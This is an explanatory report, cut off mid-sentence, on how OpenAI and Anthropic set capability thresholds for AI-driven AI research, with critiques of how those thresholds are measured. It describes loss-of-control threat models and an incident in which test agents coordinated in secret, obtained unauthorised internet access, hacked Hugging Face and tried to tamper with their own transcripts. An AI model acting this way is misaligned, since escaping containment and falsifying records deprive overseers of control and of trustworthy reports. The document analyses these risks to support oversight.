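# Recursive self-improvement thresholds in frontier AI: from improving one's own tooling to autonomous research

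## What self-improvement means and why developers set thresholds for it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and each improved system makes the next improvement faster or larger. Self-improvement is the broader term for any contribution an AI system makes to improving itself, its tools or its successors, whether or not people direct the work. This work is AI research and development (AI R&D), which includes the ideas, experiments, engineering, training runs and evaluation that produce better models. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, now give those models a growing share of this work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define a capability threshold for AI R&D, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the company says it will add safeguards or stop.

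*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a cycle in which each round of improvements adds to the capacity for improvement in the next. People, AI agents, automated tests and data centres may all take part in that cycle, so despite the word "self", a program need not rewrite its own code. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise applies the term both to a system that edits its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that nobody has reached that point.

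### How developers build a frontier model

The first large step is pretraining, in which a neural network with a vast number of adjustable values learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Such a run occupies thousands of specialised chips and can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, such as maths problems or coding jobs, and learns from which attempts succeed. Staff evaluate the model during both stages, testing what it can do, how it behaves and whether it could help someone cause harm.

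These stages involve a great deal of engineering, including writing the training code, keeping the chips running, noticing when a run has gone wrong, and serving the finished model to users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers the usual two-stage picture far too simple. Its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on the standard database of American job tasks, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories.

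A rougher division separates engineering from research judgement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which followed a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, bases this division on the two main technical jobs at AI companies. Research engineers implement experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and collect datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the available computing power. Researchers often call this second set of skills "research taste". The jobs overlap, and one person may do both, but the division matters because models have advanced much further in engineering. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability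 to choose goals.

### Four degrees of self-improvement

Contributions to AI R&D range from fixing a bug to directing a laboratory. The levels below differ in who sets the goal, who checks the result, and whether the gain contributes to the next round of improvement.

| Degree | Who sets the goal | Who checks the result | How the gain feeds the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the tools around a model | People | Engineers and automated tests | Later work runs on better software |
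| Doing assigned research tasks | People, who also fix the measure of success | The agreed measure, then a researcher | People carry the result into later models |
| Running a whole project | People choose the problem; the system chooses the experiments | People judge the finished work | People adopt the findings, if they hold at full scale |
| Choosing and running the research programme | The AI system | The AI system | Directly, with no human decision in between |

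The tools around a model include its scaffold (or harness), the software that gives it memory, instructions and the means to act, such as running code. They also include the systems on which a company builds and serves its models. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced by a factor of a thousand one class of API errors (failures in the interface through which programs exchange requests). The engineer who oversaw the work guessed that a person would have needed four years to do it. The fixes made the software around Claude more reliable without making Claude itself more capable.

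Anthropic repeats one test of assigned research tasks with every release. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing models on the same code is more informative.

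In the whole-project example, which comes from AI safety, Anthropic gave a group of Claude-powered agents the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

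There is no real example yet of an AI system choosing and running the research programme. A system at this degree would decide what the next model should be good at, divide the company's computing power among experiments, abandon the failing ones, train the successor and judge whether it was better. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and dates it "20XX?" on its timeline. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an article on whether AI can automate AI R&D, with the verdict "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

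More autonomous AI work does not always contribute more to the next model. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where an employee of a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, the practice settings in which future models train. A person assigned this work and stayed in charge throughout, yet the environments go straight into training the next model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists training data as a separate mechanism of recursive improvement, alongside better code and designs and the division of labour among many agents. The supervision project was far more autonomous, but it is uncertain how useful its finding will be to the next model.

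### From Good's argument to company policy

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. If those machines can do the same in turn, the result is what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought such a machine would probably be built in the twentieth century (quoted at organism.earth), but it was not. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in full in Scientific American's *Will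 Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

Good's argument begins with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. It does not address a system that writes excellent training code but has poor research taste, which is the case developers now face. Later writers shifted the question from whether an explosion would follow to how fast it would go. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement a system gains by reinvesting its cognitive work in improving cognition. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) contrasts Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with critics such as François Chollet, who argue that diminishing returns or more basic constraints would prevent a rapid escape from human control.

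The dispute became practical once models began to do the work. Toner and colleagues describe some observers who see the early stages of Good's loop and others who see a change as mundane as the move from paper to spreadsheets. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its job posting *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* is for staff to prepare for accelerated AI development that "may culminate in recursive self-improvement", and it places the work under loss of control. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy think tank. Company safety policies already covered dangers such as help with biological weapons, and companies added automated AI R&D as another capability to watch.

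### The threat model

A model that is good at AI research could cause harm indirectly, by speeding up AI development and weakening human supervision of it. Toner and colleagues describe both routes. As people do less of the research, they understand and control less of it. Faster progress also leaves researchers, executives and governments less time to notice a dangerous new ability and respond. If testing for dangerous abilities takes weeks, and abilities that once took a year to appear begin to arrive in weeks, the tests no longer give warning in time.

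*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI R&D needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap because AI agents leave extensive logs, other AI systems can help to read those logs, and agents can be monitored continuously in ways human staff would not accept. It could also widen the gap, because automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions to review, while people who stop doing hands-on work lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of work will overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems produce anything an expert could not understand. There are already signs of this. Anthropic says that human code review has become a new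 bottleneck, and Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The most extreme risk is loss of human control. It arises when a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is part of a research process that people no longer follow closely. Such a system could corrupt the training of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it. Chan, Winter and colleagues give an example of the second possibility. In July 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is strong evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence about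 corrupted training, because the agents were taking a test rather than building a successor. Anthropic describes a more gradual path, in which the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent but less understood until people lose control of the models.

Participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, though most agreed that it is possible and justifies preparation. AI could also speed up safety research, and superhuman ability might arrive in narrow fields long before it becomes general. But companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rule that takes effect only at public release would miss this risk.

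### Thresholds and the measurements behind them

A capability threshold is a developer's promise to take certain measures if a model gains a certain ability. These may include tighter security, closer monitoring of internal use, or a halt to deployment or further development. For automated AI R&D, IFP also proposes moving computing power and talent from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing capabilities. Setting the condition beforehand is attractive because a company that waits until a model has the ability must decide how to respond under commercial pressure and perhaps very quickly. It also lets people who disagree about how likely the ability is to appear agree on a plan, because the burdensome measures apply only if it does.

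The developer then needs to know when a model has reached X. A leading indicator moves before the change it is meant to signal, and a lagging indicator moves afterwards. Scores on research tasks can be leading indicators, because a model may pass a test before staff entrust it with similar work. A count of AI-written defects that slipped past review is a lagging indicator, because someone must first find the defects. Specialists disagree about how to classify some measures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues treat research evaluations as leading indicators, while Bodkin and colleagues list the same evaluations among the "lagging proxies" for automation. How much warning a score gives depends largely on when the developer runs the test, and a score that arrives after researchers have adopted the model internally gives very little.

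The best-known leading indicator is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can be trusted with a 12-hour job. According to Anthropic, its models' horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, in March 2024, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates, and in March 2026 Chan, Padarath and colleagues reported a horizon of one hour and ten minutes at 80% success for the most advanced model.

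Scores also depend on the scaffold, so a weak result may reflect poor software around a capable model. The tasks leave out much of research. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model, which is suitable for a test, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion of success.

Uplift measures how much faster or better people work with an AI system than without it. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. Even an accurate fourfold uplift would not mean that AI capabilities improve four times as fast, because training runs still take months and code still has to be reviewed.

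A developer therefore has to choose between conditions it can measure and conditions that capture the danger. In a survey of 25 AI researchers cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found scepticism that anyone could draw effective red lines for automated AI R&D. One researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion one is worried about.

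## OpenAI: a mid-career research engineer for every researcher

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. The framework sets two thresholds for AI R&D. A model reaches the lower one when its effect on the company's work is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", with those researchers' 2024 work as the baseline. This wording dates from version 2, which OpenAI published on 15 April 2025.

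Version 2 tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Each category has two thresholds. High marks an ability that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical marks one that opens a new route with no real precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at High in self-improvement need not be close to causing such harm. OpenAI treats High as a sign that acceleration may be starting, and requires itself to have made significant progress by then on the safety research, operations and security it would need at Critical.

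### What High measures

The definition is based on impact, so it sets no minimum level of autonomy. A model could reach High by handling thousands of small requests a day, such as writing a test or finding a bug, without ever finishing a long task alone. But a model that works unattended for a week has little impact if researchers distrust its output, or if the company lacks the chips to run it for everyone. Impact therefore depends partly on price, speed and the surrounding software. OpenAI can observe impact directly only after staff have used the model for a while, yet the framework requires a decision before deployment.

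OpenAI compares the model to an engineer, not a scientist, so a model with poor research taste can still meet the threshold. "Mid-career" and "highly performant" set the standard above a new graduate, and "assistant" means the researcher stays in charge.

A tool that transformed the work of only one team, such as the people who optimise code for the chips, would not resemble an assistant for every researcher unless OpenAI averaged the gain over the whole company. The framework does not specify whether OpenAI may do that, or how much the assistants would speed up research. If OpenAI had 500 researchers (an invented number), the assistants would add the equivalent of 500 engineers. But they would share the same chips and wait for the same training runs, so research might go much less than twice as fast.

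Fixing the baseline in 2024 stops it from drifting. If OpenAI compared each model only with its predecessor, a run of modest gains could add up to a very large one without any single model crossing the threshold. The biological row also uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But the 2024 baseline gets harder to apply over time, because anyone hired since then has no 2024 record at OpenAI. Staff may also overestimate their own gains, as METR found with developers.

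OpenAI uses proxies to address the measurement problem. Before deployment, it runs automated tests on each covered model. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, which weighs them with all the other evidence. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or an outside evaluation. Its findings are only recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may act without the group, although the board of directors can reverse a decision. The framework doesn't specify the tests for self-improvement or their indicative thresholds. The first models that OpenAI judged under version 2, o3 and o4-mini, fell below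 High.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of version 2 on the forum LessWrong, criticizes much of the document but accepts setting this threshold so high, on the grounds that "models below this threshold aren't scary in this category".

### Two routes to Critical

The Critical threshold in this row is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two conditions is enough. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second, the lagging indicator, is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months.

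Despite the label, the second condition does not strictly require full automation. OpenAI would cross the threshold if its models sped up progress fivefold, even if people there still chose every research question.

OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of the fivefold faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI does not define "several months", and how much progress occurs before the condition is met depends heavily on that duration.

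| Months at five times the 2024 pace | Equivalent months of 2024 progress | Generations, at four weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 2 |
| 3 | 15 | about 3 |
| 6 | 30 | about 6.5 |

On the three-month reading, OpenAI would make as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace would bring before it met the lagging indicator. It would have made three months' worth of that progress without the acceleration, so the acceleration adds a year's worth.

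A fresh pretraining run takes too long to fit within a four-week generation, so each generation would have to come from post-training or from overlapping runs. The example of o1 and o3 fits this, since OpenAI trained both reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, explains that advances in reasoning allow more frequent improvements, sometimes without a major new training run.

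The model must also cause the speed-up. If OpenAI doubled its computing power in the same months that it adopted a better model, someone would have to work out how much of the speed-up came from each, and the framework includes no method for doing so.

### Why self-improvement left "Model Autonomy"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, had no separate category for self-improvement. It put AI research under "Model Autonomy", together with a model's ability to survive and copy itself. A model was at High if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on OpenAI's production code. The example was a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that trains a new model to be better at editing code. A model was at Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, smuggle itself out past current security, or conduct AI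 research fully autonomously. OpenAI's example of such research was finding and validating a change that doubles compute efficiency, and it warned that a model that could do such research autonomously could set off an intelligence explosion.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might greatly speed up AI research under constant supervision but be unable to earn money online and rent servers to run copies of itself. In version 2, OpenAI separated the abilities because self-improvement carries its own risk, a rapid acceleration in capabilities that is hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo. Self-improvement also needs different tests. OpenAI made long-range autonomy and self-replication "research categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical levels, because it considered their threat models too immature for full tracking. A tracked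 category has to meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. Critics of the self-improvement row dispute that OpenAI can measure self-improvement.

The split also changed what the thresholds measure. The beta described tasks that an evaluator could set a model, whereas version 2 mostly describes effects on a company. The new High threshold can cover a model that speeds everyone up through small tasks, which a test built around one ambitious pull request might miss. The change to Critical looks less favourable, because the beta's example, a single autonomous discovery that doubles compute efficiency, is easier to recognise than version 2's superhuman scientist and is probably a lower bar.

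Version 2 places fewer restrictions on a model that reaches High than the beta did. Under the beta, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Version 2 drops the low and medium levels and lets OpenAI deploy a model at High once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

### What each level triggers

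The self-improvement row asks for less at High than the other two rows do.

| Category | Safeguards at High | Response at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; protection against misuse before external deployment | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards and security |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls; protection against misuse for external deployment; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same halt |
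| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

The required security controls include strict limits on who can access a model, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock incident response and independent audits. These controls make it harder for an outsider or a rogue employee to steal or tamper with the model, but they have little effect on what it does when a researcher legitimately asks it to write training code for its successor.

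This is a weakness, because the danger in this category arises inside the company, before any release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively suggests that internal use of a model at High in self-improvement should trigger safeguards against misalignment. Another part of version 2 could have that effect. If a model is at High in any tracked category, OpenAI may respond to long-range autonomy by asking for a report on such safeguards, but the framework lists this only as a "potential response".

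At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. The only precedent is in cybersecurity, where the same rule applies. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might be at Critical in cybersecurity, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), some Astra training and evaluation already met the new security requirements, while many other workloads remained paused.

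In practice, Critical has therefore meant a partial slowdown while safeguards improve. That may be reasonable for a model whose main danger is attacks on other people's computers. It would do less to reduce the risk from self-improvement, because continued development is itself the source of that risk.

A further clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model once a competitor had released a similar one. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's action, judge that its own adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The LessWrong reviewer welcomes the clause, because a company that can admit to lowering its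 safeguards may be less tempted to hide it, but does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. For self-improvement, confirming the rival's action could be the hardest condition to meet, since a competitor might automate its research with a system it never releases.

### A critique from LessWrong

Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026), argues that the Critical threshold is too permissive, self-certified and not measurable. It calls the clause about rivals an escape hatch.

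The critic's most striking claim is that about three years of progress could pass before the lagging indicator is triggered. The critic takes "several months" to mean six, and six months at five times the 2024 pace is 30 months of progress, which the critic rounds up to three years. If it means three, the figure is 15 months. The critic also assumes, generously to OpenAI, that the pace jumps from normal to fivefold overnight and stays there. If it climbed steadily over six months, it would average three times the old pace during the climb, and another 18 months of progress would pass before the count began. Three years is therefore too high for the simple case the critic describes, but could be too low for a more realistic one. Anthropic's twofold criterion, which the critic prefers, would be met by a smaller acceleration.

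The calculation applies only if the leading indicator has not been triggered first. That indicator is meant to let OpenAI act on an ability before its effects build up. If OpenAI tested a new model before giving it to researchers and found that it was a superhuman research scientist, it could halt at once, before months of accelerated progress had accumulated. The critic dismisses this as too late a warning, because the model would already outperform the best human researchers. Whether the critic is right depends on the danger in question. A halt at that point would still prevent the agent from building successors that nobody understands. It would be poor protection against an agent that could escape during the test, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test at the time.

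A more serious problem with relying on the leading indicator is that the speed-up might come first. Models with excellent engineering skills and mediocre taste, directed by good human scientists, could conceivably speed up progress to five times the old pace without any single model being a superhuman scientist. Only the lagging indicator would then be triggered. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical, which could prompt earlier action. However, Version 2 contains almost nothing on how to make such forecasts, and the earlier LessWrong review rates the beta better on this point.

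The objection that the threshold can't be measured is largely correct. "Superhuman" could mean better than the best person at one research task or at all of them. Models have arguably already met the first standard, as Mythos Preview's result in Anthropic's code-optimisation test suggests, but nobody has a test for the second. "Generational improvement" is just as unclear, because the time could be measured from the end of a training run, first use by staff or public release, and those dates can be months apart.

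The LessWrong critique illustrates how uncertain even the best measurements are with Epoch AI's estimate for the pace of efficiency gains in pretraining, which has a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The critic concludes that a fivefold acceleration might lie within the measurement error, but this estimate does not quite support that. If OpenAI had two independent estimates with the same proportional error, one for 2024 and one for the fast period, the interval around a measured fivefold acceleration would run from roughly 2 to 11 times. OpenAI could then tell that progress had sped up, but not whether it had reached the threshold. Post-training, the source of much of the recent progress, is even harder to measure.

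On self-certification, the critic reports that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator. Biology and cybersecurity had outside testers, including government institutes. Version 2 allows this, because under it OpenAI commissions outside tests only where it thinks a deployment warrants them and they are feasible. Outsiders would find the High definition difficult to check anyway, since the evidence is how OpenAI's own staff work. They could more easily check the leading indicator for Critical, by giving an agent research problems and judging the results.

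The critic instead proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as determined by an independent body. Two months is the critic's guess at how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The critic concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, but cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance. Assuming a doubling time of 3.5 months, the critic expects models to reach the threshold in roughly two years. They may reach it sooner, because two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, less than five doublings from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, and five doublings take about 17 months.

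A fixed number would be harder for a company to reinterpret under commercial pressure than "superhuman" or "several months". But METR would need tasks that take skilled people around two months, with reliable human times for comparison, and those tasks would have to resemble research more closely than neatly scored programming problems do. A model's horizon could also reach two months while shortages of computing power held back AI progress, or stay below two months while many agents doing shorter tasks sped up a whole laboratory. The proposal would work better as a replacement for the undefined leading indicator than as a substitute for measuring the rate of progress.

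### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI has promised to revise the framework but appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026. If so, the April 2025 wording of the self-improvement row still applies.

OpenAI made the promise in its 18 August post, after the Hugging Face incident and the first evidence about Astra. It wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment, but it gave no date and did not mention the self-improvement thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates from December 2023, but the definitions in this row come from the newer version 2. Earlier in August, OpenAI had said that it first published the framework well before models approached their present level in several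 areas, including self-improvement.

OpenAI's later statements keep the old vocabulary. On 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company gave a small group of vetted customers a model it rated Critical under the existing levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry, separate from the company's own High and Critical levels.

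OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also separate, although it covers some of the same ground. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it places self-improvement under loss of control, with three tiers. In the middle tier, a model's impact is broadly that of an expert carrying out complex, sustained tasks, and the model can reliably evade detection. In the top tier, it surpasses the most expert people on most complex projects and works autonomously for long periods. The tiers don't use a 2024 baseline or a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, so the legal document does not replace the row.

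OpenAI's practice has changed more than its text. Constantin reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It estimated that the monitoring would take about 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. By November, the monitoring covered every internal deployment with tools. OpenAI now supervises models doing AI research internally much more closely than the High row for self-improvement requires, but it could relax that supervision without changing the row.

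## Anthropic: from an automated junior researcher to a doubled rate of progress

Anthropic sets its threshold for AI R&D in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework that it first published in September 2023. The threshold began as a comparison with a junior employee. It is now a doubled rate of AI progress, compared with the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical row. Anthropic has worded the threshold five ways since October 2024, and most of the changes altered which models would cross it.

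### The junior researcher and the thousandfold year

The 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research. Its nearest equivalent was autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic reduced that ability to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, and added a threshold for AI R&D. According to ETO's archive entry for that version, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would cross the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically speed up what Anthropic calls effective scaling.

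Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements that get more out of the same chips. A model could plausibly replace a junior researcher long before it greatly affected that growth, so Anthropic soon split the threshold in two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) calls the automated junior researcher AI R&D-4 and the dramatic acceleration AI R&D-5.

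Anthropic quantified AI R&D-5 as a thousandfold rise, observed or projected, in the effective compute of the world's most capable model within a single year. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power behind frontier training runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, with better algorithms worth another factor of 2.8 and post-training improvements a factor of 3. Together these multiply effective compute by about 35 a year, so two years of progress at that rate would multiply it by 35 × 35, or roughly a thousand.

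The threefold figure was an informal estimate, and squaring it magnifies any error. The target would be about 550 times if the true value were 2, and about 2,200 times if it were 4. The calculation also doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes of progress. A surge in chip purchases could produce a thousandfold increase in a year with little help from AI, and only the words "ability to cause" in the definition would exclude it.

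For a model at AI R&D-4, Anthropic required security strong enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The company would also have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. For AI R&D-5, it also required protection against theft by states.

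For a while, Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out if a model could not yet handle, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could, the company had to test for the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both threshold definitions, which applied until February 2026.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

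On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which partly served as an affirmative case, though Anthropic did not concede that the model had crossed the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but argued that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give a reliable answer for Opus 5.

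Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes a question about whether Opus 4.6 could serve within three months as a "drop-in L4", a substitute for an employee at that grade. Staff who use a model every day know things about it that tests don't capture, but to answer this question they had to imagine a workplace that does not exist yet.

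The survey appeared in Anthropic's first Risk Report, a new type of document that assesses the danger from all its models together. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated R&D and concluded that the survey was weak evidence, because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. METR had also found in earlier research that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe through automated R&D was very low, because its own evaluations suggested this and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. That evidence arrived after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model.

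### Version 3.0 replaces the employee with a pace

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement, Anthropic dropped its junior-researcher threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, has one threshold for automated R&D, which covers systems that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed once it judged a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new wording keeps the doubling and the historical baseline from AI R&D-5 but omits the thousandfold figure.

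Version 3.0 therefore raised the lowest threshold considerably. A model able to do everything a new researcher does would have triggered stronger security and a written case about misalignment under version 2.2. Under version 3.0, it crosses no threshold in this row unless it can also double the pace of progress.

Explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability thresholds set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the available tests could not settle whether they had crossed them. Its main example came from biology, where laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time the trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one was a weak argument for action.

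The timing invites suspicion, since Anthropic retired AI R&D-4 just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below that threshold. In Anthropic's defence, version 3.0 covers part of the danger behind AI R&D-4 in a separate row, for systems with enough access and ability to sabotage an AI company's work, for example by manipulating the training of their successors. That row can apply to a model that could not replace a single employee. But version 3.0 dropped an early stage in the measurement of research ability. Anthropic acknowledges in the R&D row that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds "may be sensible", but had not added any by July 2026.

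### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

In version 3.0, "compress two years" could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in one year, as much as it would in two normal years.

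The example shows why the second reading is much easier to satisfy. Suppose AI helps researchers find better algorithms but doesn't bring new chips sooner. Compute still grows threefold in a year, so algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers who doubled their output would fall well short of that, even if scarce chips and long training runs didn't hold them back.

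Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was testing that spring, would fall on opposite sides of the threshold under the two readings. The median member of Anthropic's research staff estimated that the model increased output fourfold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Even if both numbers are inflated, and lines of code are a poor measure of research, they are strong evidence that productivity had doubled, but little evidence of whether capabilities were improving at twice the normal pace. If Anthropic had chosen the productivity reading, it would have found it very hard to argue that Mythos Preview was below the threshold.

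Version 3.1 also divided the threshold into two alternatives:

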